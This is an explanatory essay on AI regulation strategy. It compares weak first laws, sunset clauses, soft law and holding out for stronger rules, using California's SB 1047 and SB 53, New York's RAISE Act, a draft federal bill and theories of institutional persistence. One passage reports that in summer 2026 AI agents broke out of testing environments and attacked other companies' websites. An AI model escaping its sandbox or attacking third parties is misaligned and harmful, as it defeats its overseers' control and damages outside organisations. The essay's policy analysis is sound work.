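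The main weakness of the common law is that it depends on a victim tracing the harm to a company and suing one that can pay. That can work for a mayor or a car crash. It would work badly for a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, because the damage could far exceed the developer's assets. Much of Dickinson's history concerns scares about novels, comic books and other media, which were never likely to kill many people. He and Frazier make an exception for "truly novel, systemic risks" and would add temporary statutes to the common law to address them. Those risks most worry Winter and Bullock, so the two sides disagree about them mainly over whether a law should expire.

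The two-period example gave waiting a value of 0 if no law passed. Including the courts makes little difference to the example, because they keep working whether or not the legislature acts, unless a new statute displaces them.

### Rules without legislation

Companies can also face rules that no legislature has passed. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, recommends "soft law", meaning measures that courts can't directly enforce, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only legislation could govern nanotechnology. By 2021, the United States still had no law specific to it.

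Soft law works when there is a way to enforce it. Leading journals, for example, won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. But Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. Marchant also admits that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits.

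Thierer, on the blog Technology Liberation Front in 2022, recommends soft law as a backup plan even to people who want strict regulation, because Congress so rarely passes technology laws. He adds that existing agencies have a good deal of power. The federal road safety agency can recall cars, and the Food and Drug Administration cracked down on the genetic testing company 23andMe. For many AI products, then, the government wouldn't have to create a new institution, though it is less clear which agency could recall a general-purpose language model.

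Dean Ball wants new private institutions to do much of the early work. In *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he agrees that "we are unlikely to get the rules right on the first try" and concludes that whoever makes the rules must be able to change them quickly. He doesn't want governments to have that freedom, because they can imprison people and seize their property and he thinks their rules should therefore be predictable. Private bodies could experiment and even compete, and governments could later adopt whatever worked.

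This is a version of the argument for building early, but with private institutions instead of public ones. Ball admits that it means trusting the AI field with a lot of power, and he wants transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies, which would probably require some legislation after all. He compares much of today's AI policy to arguing about environmental permits on a spaceship bound for Mars. One reader replied that permits would quickly become a priority for the colonists if somebody planned to pour toxic chemicals into their water supply.

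Soft law can also be hard to get rid of. American comic-book publishers adopted a voluntary code in 1954 under threat of federal regulation, and by Dickinson's own account it stifled them for decades.

### Sunset, sunrise and review

If legislators insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier would include three clauses in it. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to show that it works. A sunrise clause delays the law until the government meets some condition, such as having staff who can evaluate companies' filings. A review clause requires a later check on whether the law reduced the harm it targeted, and specifies in advance who will do the review, what they will measure, and which findings would lead to revision or repeal.

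The sunrise clause resembles Winter and Bullock's plan to hire first and regulate later, but opponents could keep a law with such a clause from taking effect by refusing to fund the staff.

Dickinson and Frazier don't expect American legislators to write statutes like this. Legislators would have to pay for evaluators, reopen their own decisions and explain changes that look like backtracking, while voters reward visible action. Dickinson and Frazier therefore turn to the courts. Their pessimism is also a problem for the argument for building early, because legislators who won't write a review clause may not write other good procedures for change.

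Utah is a small counterexample. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act requires people in licensed professions, such as accountants and nurses, to tell clients when they are dealing with generative AI. The act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire on 7 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Within a year, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) had moved that date to 1 July 2027, and a companion bill had narrowed the act.

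### The arithmetic of expiry

In the original example, a flawed law that nobody improved went on producing v in the second period. If the law lapses instead, the second period is worth 0 unless legislators pass good rules. The expected total from enacting the law becomes

v + rV,

and enacting is better than waiting when

v > −(r − c)V.

With r = 0.5, c = 0.2 and V = 100, the limit is −30, so a government can accept an expiring first law that does up to 30 of harm. If the law is permanent, the government can accept up to 20 in each period. At those limits, the expected harm over the two periods is 30 in both cases, but the expiring law does all of its harm in the first period.

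Expiring laws are harder to keep because opponents only have to block a renewal vote, whereas they would have to win a vote to repeal a permanent law. Passing good rules may then be nearly as hard as if there had been no first law. If r falls to 0.3, the tolerable harm falls to 10. Legislators may also renew a bad law unchanged because that is easiest.

| Version of the first law | Chance of good rules later | Lowest v at which enacting is as good as waiting |
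|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.5 | −20 |
| Lapses unless legislators improve it | 0.5 | −30 |
| As above, but they renew it unchanged half the times they fail to improve it | 0.5 | −24 |
| Lapses, and renewal is nearly as hard as first passage | 0.3 | −10 |

With these numbers, a sunset clause is worth adding only if it leaves the chance of good rules above 0.4. Below that, for any v, either a permanent law or no law is better than an expiring one. Expiry is also a disadvantage when the first law is good. If v is +20, the permanent law is worth 80 and the expiring one 70, because half the time a useful law lapses with nothing to replace it.

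The example leaves out the effort of passing the first law, which a sunset may reduce. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass, and they suggest that the clauses affect whether the parties can compromise. A legislator who dislikes a bill may accept it if it expires after three years. If so, a sunset makes a law easier to create but possibly harder to improve later.

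### What happens when the date arrives

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of the temporary laws in his study of Israeli legislation had expired, although people often assume that such laws hardly ever end. Temporary laws also grew from 3.49% of the laws that the first Knesset (Israel's parliament) enacted to 15.41% in the 19th. The finding doesn't show that the bad laws were the ones that lapsed, and some probably ended because they had served their purpose. Evidence on how temporary laws work in practice is still scarce, as Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) notes in the journal version.

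Emergency laws may be harder to end. Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), responding to the Covid-19 restrictions, concluded that sunset clauses often fail to limit how long such laws last, and that their effectiveness depends on proper reviews. The legal scholar Gersen, whose case study was American laws passed after the September 11 attacks, recommended temporary legislation as the normal choice in some fields but warned of "a potential political dark side". One risk is that every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to rewrite the law.

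American states have mostly applied sunsets to agencies rather than to individual laws. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset statutes in 1976. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes such laws as a key tool for legislatures seeking to assert themselves against the executive branch, which often dominates state government. Legislatures may therefore use sunset reviews as much to gain power as to improve rules.

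Texas still ends agencies unless its legislature renews them. In a recent cycle, its sunset commission put forward 100 statutory reforms and 106 instructions to managers, with estimated savings of $135 million over five years, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). This is the best evidence that an expiry date can produce reform, because the deadline makes somebody examine each agency and draft the changes. But Texas works on a 12-year cycle. Some German states put a five-year limit on their laws, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's study of sunset and review clauses, and even that would be long for rules about AI.

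Reviews may also stop working after a while. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the economist Ryan Quandt reports that early enthusiasm for sunset laws had faded by the 1990s, and that several states repealed theirs or replaced them with softer performance audits. He also summarises his research with Tanner Jones, which used about 60 years of data from American states. They associate sunset laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years, which is too large to be a believable effect of a review procedure, and the figure shrinks meaningfully when they exclude poorly matched states. They also found that the gains taper off about five years after adoption, which they attribute to early reviews removing the worst agencies and the survivors learning how to pass later ones. Quandt therefore wants renewal to require a real vote, with no automatic extensions.

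### Interests that grow while governments wait

Dickinson and Frazier describe companies adapting to a law and then defending it, but companies adapt to the absence of a law in the same way. Dickinson warns that privacy rules could prevent new apps, because investors won't finance them without revenue from data-sharing and targeted advertising. Those business models developed while the United States had no general federal privacy law. Thierer wrote that by 2022 Congress had been trying and failing to pass one for at least a dozen years.

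Driverless cars are a similar case. Thierer reports that bills to create a federal framework failed session after session, even though many people in both parties wanted one. He blames how fast the technology was changing, Congress's limited attention, and opposition from unions and trial lawyers. Because trial lawyers make their living from lawsuits, the common-law system that Dickinson and Frazier would leave in place already has a group with a financial interest in keeping it, much like the compliance industries they worry about.

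In the two-period example, such interests lower c. If c falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while r stays at 0.5, a permanent law is worth passing even if it does about 27 in harm each period, and an expiring law is worth passing if it does up to 40. If the AI industry gains political power, c would fall further, and r could fall too, since the same companies would lobby against reforming an existing law. Dickinson and Frazier give good evidence that statutes create their own defenders, but they don't compare those defenders with the ones that a long wait creates.

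## The case for holding out for stronger rules

Some people who want AI regulation soon would still vote against a weak bill because they expect it to make a strong law less likely. Public pressure after a scandal doesn't last long, and a weak law can use it up. Legislators can tell voters they have dealt with AI and move on to other subjects. Companies that accepted the law can then defend it as a settlement and accuse anyone who asks for more of reopening it.

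Unlike Dickinson and Frazier, who worry that a first law will do too much, these critics worry that it will do too little. In the two-period example, both groups think r is lower than c. Suppose the chance of good rules in the second period is 0.2 after a weak law and 0.3 after holding out. The weak law is then worth passing only if its benefit in each period exceeds 0.1 × 100 / 1.8, or about 5.6.

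The same formula gives the chance of success that holding out requires. If the weak law does good worth 10 in each period, its expected total is 1.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 38, so holding out is better only if its chance of producing good rules is above 38%. Even if the weak law ruled out any later improvement, it would be worth 20 over the two periods, and holding out would need more than a 20% chance. The case for holding out therefore has to show that a strong law is achievable, as well as that weak laws block strong ones. Sometimes a strong law isn't achievable. Congress may later pass only a weaker version of a failed bill, and the trade charter of 1948 never took effect.

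### Early winners

The best-known evidence that a first step can block the next one comes from the former communist countries, many of which stalled halfway to a market economy. In *Winners Take All* (1998), the political scientist Joel Hellman found that opposition from people who had gained from the first reforms did more damage than opposition from people who had lost jobs or savings. Many economists had feared that the second group would vote the reformers out before the benefits arrived.

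Suppose a government frees foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of oil low. A manager with the right contacts can buy oil cheaply at home and sell it abroad at the world price. The manager doesn't want communism back, but doesn't want the government to free prices either, because that would end the profit. Hellman called the result a "partial reform equilibrium", in which the early winners have the motive and the money to block further reform. He also found that countries with more political competition reformed further than those whose governments were shielded from voters.

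An AI law that only requires companies to publish safety plans could also create winners who resist further reform. A developer that already writes such plans could comply easily and point to the law when criticised, and it would lose both advantages if legislators added audits or licences. But the law wouldn't make the developer much richer. The managers in Hellman's study owed their profits to half-finished reform, whereas AI companies would earn most of their money with no law at all. A weak AI law may therefore give them a reason to oppose stronger rules without giving them much more power to do so. Someone who rejects a weak bill also has to believe that waiting will lead to fuller reform, and Hellman's study doesn't show that the stalled countries would have reformed more fully by starting later.

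### California's strong bill and its weaker successor

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm from those models. The bill would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

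Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large system. He feared it would give the public "a false sense of security". People who hold out for stronger rules make the same objection to weak laws, but Newsom used it to block a strong one. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

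A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects employees who report violations. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. Anthropic (2025) had endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after Assembly amendments settled its main terms, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047.

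In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other companies' websites. Public alarm grew, and on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, including some he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Earlier that month he had signed two laws on AI auditors. One requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and the other offers them an optional state credential, but neither requires developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

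The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set minimum standards for all AI companies and have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and that whistleblower protection would also cover contractors and former employees.

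| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers submit them to the attorney general | Developers publish them | Independent auditors check them against state standards |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Required, by auditors whom the state licenses |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No such duty | Developers must show they can do it, and the state can order it in an emergency |

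SB 53 doesn't seem to have used up public pressure, since Governor Newsom was asking for more within a year of signing it. But it took several alarming incidents to revive his interest, and without them a weak law might well have satisfied him. By early December 2026, his recommendations were still only proposals. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly after taking office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported.

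Without SB 53, California's legislators might have written a stronger bill from scratch in the autumn of 2026, when alarm was high. However, several of the recommendations extend duties that SB 53 already imposes, for example by adding checks on the frameworks that companies now have to publish. A legislature starting afresh would have had to argue about those duties as well.

### New York cuts its law back

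New York provides better evidence for holding out. In 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it in 2026. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

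She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the text with California's, limited the law to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and lowered the penalties. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York weakened it before any company had to obey it.

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had pressed for the changes. SB 53 gave Hochul a milder text that another large state, California, had already accepted. California's weak first law probably led New York to weaken a stronger bill. Without SB 53, though, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

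The amendments also set up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services with broad power to make and enforce rules. California has no equivalent. New York gave up some of the law's substance for a better institutional structure, which is roughly the trade-off that the argument for building early recommends. Someone holding out for stronger rules could fairly reply that nobody knows whether the office will use its power to strengthen them.

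The bargaining also shows when holding out works. Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite and treated it as her best offer. Legislators refused to weaken the bill that much, and the two sides seemed to be at a stalemate. Legislative leaders eventually got some of what they wanted, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul wanted a law that she could present to voters, so the legislators' refusal put pressure on her. The legislators also held out for only days or weeks, with a finished bill on her desk, which is much less risky than rejecting a law and hoping for a better one years later.

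Illinois then went further than California and New York. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which resembles their laws but also requires yearly third-party audits from 2028, a duty California had dropped ten months earlier. Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet objected to the audits, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The earlier, weaker laws didn't stop Illinois from passing a stronger one, and at least one large company didn't use them to resist more regulation there.

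### What SB 53 can teach the legislature

Supporters of SB 53 reply that the law is partly a way to learn what the next one should contain. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), also published by the Carnegie Endowment, says the law should produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. SB 53 gives the state information through incident reports, whistleblowers, and yearly recommendations on updating the law's definitions.

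None of the three had led to an amendment by early December 2026. The first yearly recommendation isn't due until 2027, so its absence means little. But the November proposals came from an executive order, and Newsom was responding to attacks that were already public. The law's reporting channels seem to have played little part.

One reason may be that SB 53 requires too little information. It requires reports only of incidents that meet a high bar, such as those involving deaths, and Newsom told his agencies to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the summer's attacks. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws also don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep.

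The idea that a law's form can make up for weak content has a serious problem. A reporting channel is part of a law's form, but what companies must report through it depends on the definition of an incident, which is part of the law's content. If that definition is too narrow, a company could fully comply while officials learned about its worst failures from the newspapers.

Wiener himself expected the law to expand. In February 2026 he predicted that audits could return under the next governor and said it was too early to judge a law that had been in force for a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). His prediction seems more likely to come true now than it did then.

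### Why pre-emption raises the stakes

A weak state law leaves other states free to pass stronger ones, as Illinois did, but a weak federal law that pre-empts state law can remove existing stronger rules and prevent new ones.

Whether a federal law pre-empts the states can decide whether it is worth passing. Suppose that after a weak federal law, Congress has a 20% chance of improving it, and the states separately have a 25% chance of supplying good rules themselves. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. If the law pre-empts the states, only Congress's 20% remains. Suppose also, as before, that holding out has a 30% chance of success. Without pre-emption, the law is worth passing even if it does harm of about 6 in each period. With pre-emption, it has to do good worth about 5.6. This example overstates what the states would add, since their rules would seldom be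 as good as national ones, and the two chances wouldn't really be independent. But a pre-emption clause could still make an otherwise worthwhile bill worth opposing.

Advocates debated this in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo independent evaluations. It would also override state and local rules on risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

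Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had a reason to want limits on that power, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

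The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, thought the bill would protect people from catastrophes less than existing law does. He was angriest that it seemed to stop states from suspending a dangerous model while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, pointed out that Anthropic's June framework had opposed pre-emption without a rigorous federal regime. He found the bill weaker than that framework and, in places, than state laws already in force.

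Bullock was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and giving Anthropic some credit for proposing it. But he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from the summer, which would give the government much more power to write rules and stop models in an emergency. He granted that someone who distrusts the president might reasonably want to limit those powers. He was also surprised that the government would not license the auditors, since developers could then choose the cheapest and least demanding ones. A supporter of building early can therefore reject a particular first law because of its design. This one would give regulators almost no power to write new rules and would stop states from making up for that.

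Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. He conceded that the pre-emption wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and look for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". Anthropic had not presented a final text by 22 October, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI official, attacked the bill from the other side, saying it could burden startups.

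Cimino explained that the draft's risk thresholds came directly from California law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the summer's incidents had shown the thresholds to be too high. An attack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, would not have met them. The episode is good evidence for the holdouts' claim about settlements, because California's legislators had accepted the thresholds as a compromise, and a year later a company could offer them as the starting point for a national law. The bill did improve on earlier proposals by letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, which Mowshowitz welcomed.

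His main objection was timing. In October, Congress was near the end of its term and he expected Democrats to gain seats, so he saw no reason to accept a compromise that had made sense in June. The election then gave Democrats the House and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

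That raises the value of c, though perhaps by less than the holdouts hope. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI development, can veto what passes. A strong federal law may have to wait until 2029. But the states can keep legislating, and Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November. People who reject a federal bill because of its pre-emption clause would still have the California, New York and Illinois laws, so they would give up much less by holding out than Californians would have by rejecting SB 53 in 2025.

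## Is an existing institution easier to change than a new one is to create?

People who want to build AI institutions early think good rules are more likely after a flawed first law than after none, and their critics think the reverse. Both sides have argued mostly from examples. Political scientists and economists have studied the general question for decades. Some have developed theories of why institutions last, and others have counted how often laws and agencies change or end. Little of their work concerns AI, and more of it is about whether institutions survive than whether they improve.

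### Treaties and international bodies

The clearest statement of the premise comes from international relations, where Keohane (1984) argued in *After Hegemony* that international regimes are easier to maintain than to create. A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow on a subject such as trade or money. Keohane wanted to explain why the International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) were still running in the 1980s, although the United States no longer dominated the world economy as it had when it sponsored them.

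Keohane argued that creating a regime is hard because governments can't easily tell whether others will keep their promises, and because every agreement takes negotiating. The postwar bodies needed a dominant power to set them up, and the International Energy Agency was created only after a sudden crisis. Once a regime exists, members know more about one another, their officials meet regularly, and nobody has to renegotiate first principles for each new issue. Governments can also trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Keohane concluded that it makes sense for governments to modify a regime they dislike, where they can, before trying to start over. He expected regimes to evolve more often than they die.

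This is close to the claim that the argument for building early depends on, but Keohane inferred it from how hard institutions are to create and didn't measure how hard they are to change. He also gave a reason to expect little improvement, which is that the founders' effort is a sunk cost, so a regime can persist even when every member would prefer somewhat different rules. Some of the changes he described were for the worse. In 1971 the United States broke the postwar monetary arrangements on its own. Later it got round GATT's limits on import quotas by having exporting countries restrict their own sales "voluntarily".

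Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, describe the order in which governments try their options when a new problem arises. Governments first use the institution that usually handles such problems, for example by referring a new virus to the World Health Organization. If that doesn't work, they select another existing body, then try to change the rules of one, and create a new one only as a last resort. They stop at the first option that is good enough, because they can't predict the outcome of every option.

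New institutions are therefore rarely created, and mostly after a breakdown or a major crisis. By the mid-nineteenth century, for example, merchants in Egypt were calling for a way to settle international trade disputes, but the Mixed Courts opened only in 1876, after long negotiations. They were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year by the mid-1920s and lasted until 1949.

If governments usually try to change an existing institution before creating a new one, they presumably expect change to take less effort, but that doesn't show that change is easy. Governments create institutions mainly for problems that existing ones couldn't handle, so the recorded cases of creation are probably the hard ones. If governments stop at the first option that is good enough, that is also a problem for the argument for building early. A mediocre AI treaty might be good enough, and its members would then leave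 it alone until it failed in some obvious way.

The distinction between changing and creating an institution is also unclear. Jupille and colleagues count small adjustments to an institution's rules as ordinary use and reserve "change" for something like revising a founding treaty, so a yearly revision of a computing threshold would count as use. They also accept that governments always create institutions among others that already exist, so a creation can look like a change when those others are considered too. Under SB 53, California's first law on frontier AI, incident reports go to an emergency office that the state already had. A first enactment like that may take much less effort than the word "creation" suggests.

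### When several bodies have to agree

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to make a change. The House, the Senate and the president are veto players over federal law, although Congress can override the president with large enough majorities. George Tsebelis, the political scientist who developed veto player theory, argued that policy becomes harder to change as the players' preferences grow further apart.

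As an invented example of what this implies for first laws, suppose AI laws range in strictness from 0 (no law) to 100. The House prefers a strictness of 50, the Senate 60 and the president 70. Each accepts any proposal that is closer to its preferred strictness than the law in force is.

| Law in force | House accepts | Senate accepts | President accepts | What all three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
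| None (0) | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | Almost any law |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 100 | A stricter law, up to 60 |
| 55 | 45 to 55 | 55 to 65 | 55 to 85 | No change |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 | A stricter law, up to 90 |

In this example, creating a law is easy and improving it is hard, the reverse of the premise. With no law in force, the three bodies can agree on almost anything because they all dislike having no law. Once they pass one at 55, between the positions the House and the Senate prefer, no change will get through until somebody's preferences change.

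The second row illustrates the holdouts' worry with numbers. After a weak law at 40, the strictest reform the House will accept is 60. With no law, the House would have preferred a law at 90 to nothing, so the Senate and the president could have offered it and refused to consider anything else. That only works if the House believes the Senate and the president would rather have no law than a milder one, as New York's legislators found when they bargained with Governor Hochul.

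The last row supports building early. As its computing threshold goes out of date, a law that began at 55 might be worth only 10 a few years later, and all three bodies would then want to repair it. But a president who wanted no regulation at all would welcome the decay, and nobody could have passed the law in the first place or repaired it later.

The example leaves out the effort of drafting a bill, building a coalition and getting legislators' attention, which can be greater for a first law. But it shows that the difficulty of passing a law also depends on how far the law in force is from what the veto players want. A modest first law can reduce that distance enough to remove the pressure for a better one.

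### Beneficiaries who invest in a policy

Under Pierson's increasing returns, which the first section explained with an urn, leaving a path becomes harder each year. Two economists worked out one part of this process exactly.

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, suggest that policies persist because people invest to benefit from them, and the investment makes the policy worth more to them afterwards. They criticise the usual explanation, in which interest groups form to defend a policy that benefits them. They ask why farmers organised well enough to keep a subsidy could not also have obtained it if they had never had it before. An explanation of persistence therefore has to identify something that the policy itself changed.

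In their model, a firm can operate in an ordinary sector or in one that the policy favours, and moving between them is costly. After the first period, a politician decides whether the policy will be in force in the second. The firm can offer the politician a contribution. With illustrative numbers that meet their conditions:

- The firm earns 10 in the ordinary sector. In the favoured sector it earns 14 with the policy and 6 without it.
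- Moving costs 3.
- If the policy is in force and the firm is in the favoured sector, other citizens lose 9.
- The politician will sacrifice 2 units of society's wealth for 1 unit of personal gain.

Suppose there was no policy in the first period, so the firm stayed in the ordinary sector. Getting the policy now would let it earn 14 − 3 = 11 instead of 10, so it would pay at most 1 for the policy. Society's total wealth would fall by 8, from 10 to 14 − 3 − 9 = 2. The politician would want at least 4 in compensation, so the policy would not pass.

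Now suppose the policy was in force in the first period and the firm moved. The firm earns 14 if the policy stays. If the policy is removed, the firm moves back and earns 10 − 3 = 7, so it would pay up to 7 to keep the policy. Society now loses only 2 from keeping it, because removing it would waste another move, and the politician wants only 1 to keep it. The policy therefore stays, so the same firm, politician and policy produce opposite results depending on whether the policy existed before.

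If moving cost nothing, past policy would not affect later policy. Coate and Morris therefore expect a policy to be more persistent where its beneficiaries have sunk more money. Their result also requires that the citizens who lose from the policy are too scattered to make a counter-offer. Both conditions seem plausible for compulsory AI audits, since auditing firms would have sunk money into them and customers would hardly notice the cost.

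Defenders of this kind oppose only some changes. Auditing firms might campaign for stricter audits or for audits of more companies, since both would bring them business. They would be much less likely to support replacing audits with a better method that somebody else provides. So the investment makes some reforms easier and others harder, and the reforms it makes easier aren't necessarily good.

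Coate and Morris also found that politicians who correctly expect a policy to persist may refuse to introduce it, even when it would benefit everyone in the short run. Persistence can therefore make an institution harder to create. A legislator might support an AI agency as an experiment but vote against a permanent one.

### Voters who can't tell whether they will gain

Uncertainty can be enough to make a policy persist, even without lobbying, according to a 1991 theory by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik that Coate and Morris summarise. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty know they will gain. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose, all by the same amount, but none of the 60 knows which group they are in. Each of them has a two-in-three chance of losing, so each expects to lose and votes no. The reform fails 60–40.

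Now suppose the reform takes effect anyway, perhaps because a foreign lender made a loan conditional on it. The 20 discover that they have gained and join the original 40 in supporting it. A motion to repeal the reform then fails 60–40, even though the same 100 people would have voted against adopting it.

This explains why a first law can survive once in force, which looks like strong support for building early. But the same uncertainty also protects the law's flaws, because an amendment is itself a reform with uncertain winners and losers. If 40 people know they will gain from the amendment and the other 60 face the same odds as before, it also fails 60–40.

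A first law can make reform easier if it teaches people how they would fare under a better one. Suppose a narrow AI law has run for a few years, and 36 of the 60 uncertain voters have worked out how a wider version would affect them. Twelve would gain and 24 would lose. Those who would lose vote no, as do the 24 who are still uncertain, but the 12 who would gain join the original 40 supporters, and the wider law passes 52–48. In this way r could exceed c. However, a country that waited might learn the same thing from its neighbours' laws.

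Uncertainty can also produce laws that don't last. Suppose 40 people know they will lose from a reform, and the other 60 expect to gain, though 25 of them will actually lose. The reform passes 60–40, but once the 25 discover that they have lost, it is repealed 65–35. Jupille and colleagues report something similar about international agreements in the book's *Conclusion* (2013). When governments did not know how severely a new arrangement would favour some of them over others, they reached agreement fairly quickly, but later modification was inevitable and contentious. Many people negotiating about AI now face the same uncertainty, which may help them agree but cause bitter arguments over the first amendments.

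### Close votes and second attempts

Researchers have since measured some of what theory can only suggest. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) collected the histories of more than 800 policies on which American states had held close referendums since 1900, counting a vote as close if it fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Measures that narrowly passed and measures that narrowly failed probably had about equally strong support, so large differences between the two groups decades later are likely to come from the result of the vote.

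A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in force, against just under 40% of the narrowly failed ones. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern for legislation and for referendums outside the United States, though with smaller samples over shorter periods.

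These figures support one part of the case for acting early, because a policy that narrowly loses a vote often never passes. But after a century, about 20% of the winners were out of force and nearly 40% of the losers had come into force, so voters' initial rejections were reversed about twice as often as their approvals. The figures therefore don't show that creating a policy is harder than removing one. They also don't show that surviving policies improved. Freitas-Groff asked whether the policy or some version of it was in place, so a law that legislators had strengthened and one that they had weakened could both count as survivors.

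He attributes persistence to falling salience, meaning that people stop paying attention. Subjects tend to reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high. Afterwards interest returns to normal, and neither side has enough energy to reopen the question. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built their own support over time. That counts against applying Coate and Morris's argument too widely, since many of these laws seem to have lasted without anyone investing in them.

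If companies are defending a bad rule, a reformer has to defeat them, but if everyone has forgotten it, the reformer mainly has to get legislators interested, which may be easier but is still the hard part of passing any law. Freitas-Groff also found that policies persisted less when they were likely to attract more interest after the vote. AI policies probably fit that description, as the summer of 2026 suggested, so a first AI law may be easier to strengthen or weaken than the average state policy.

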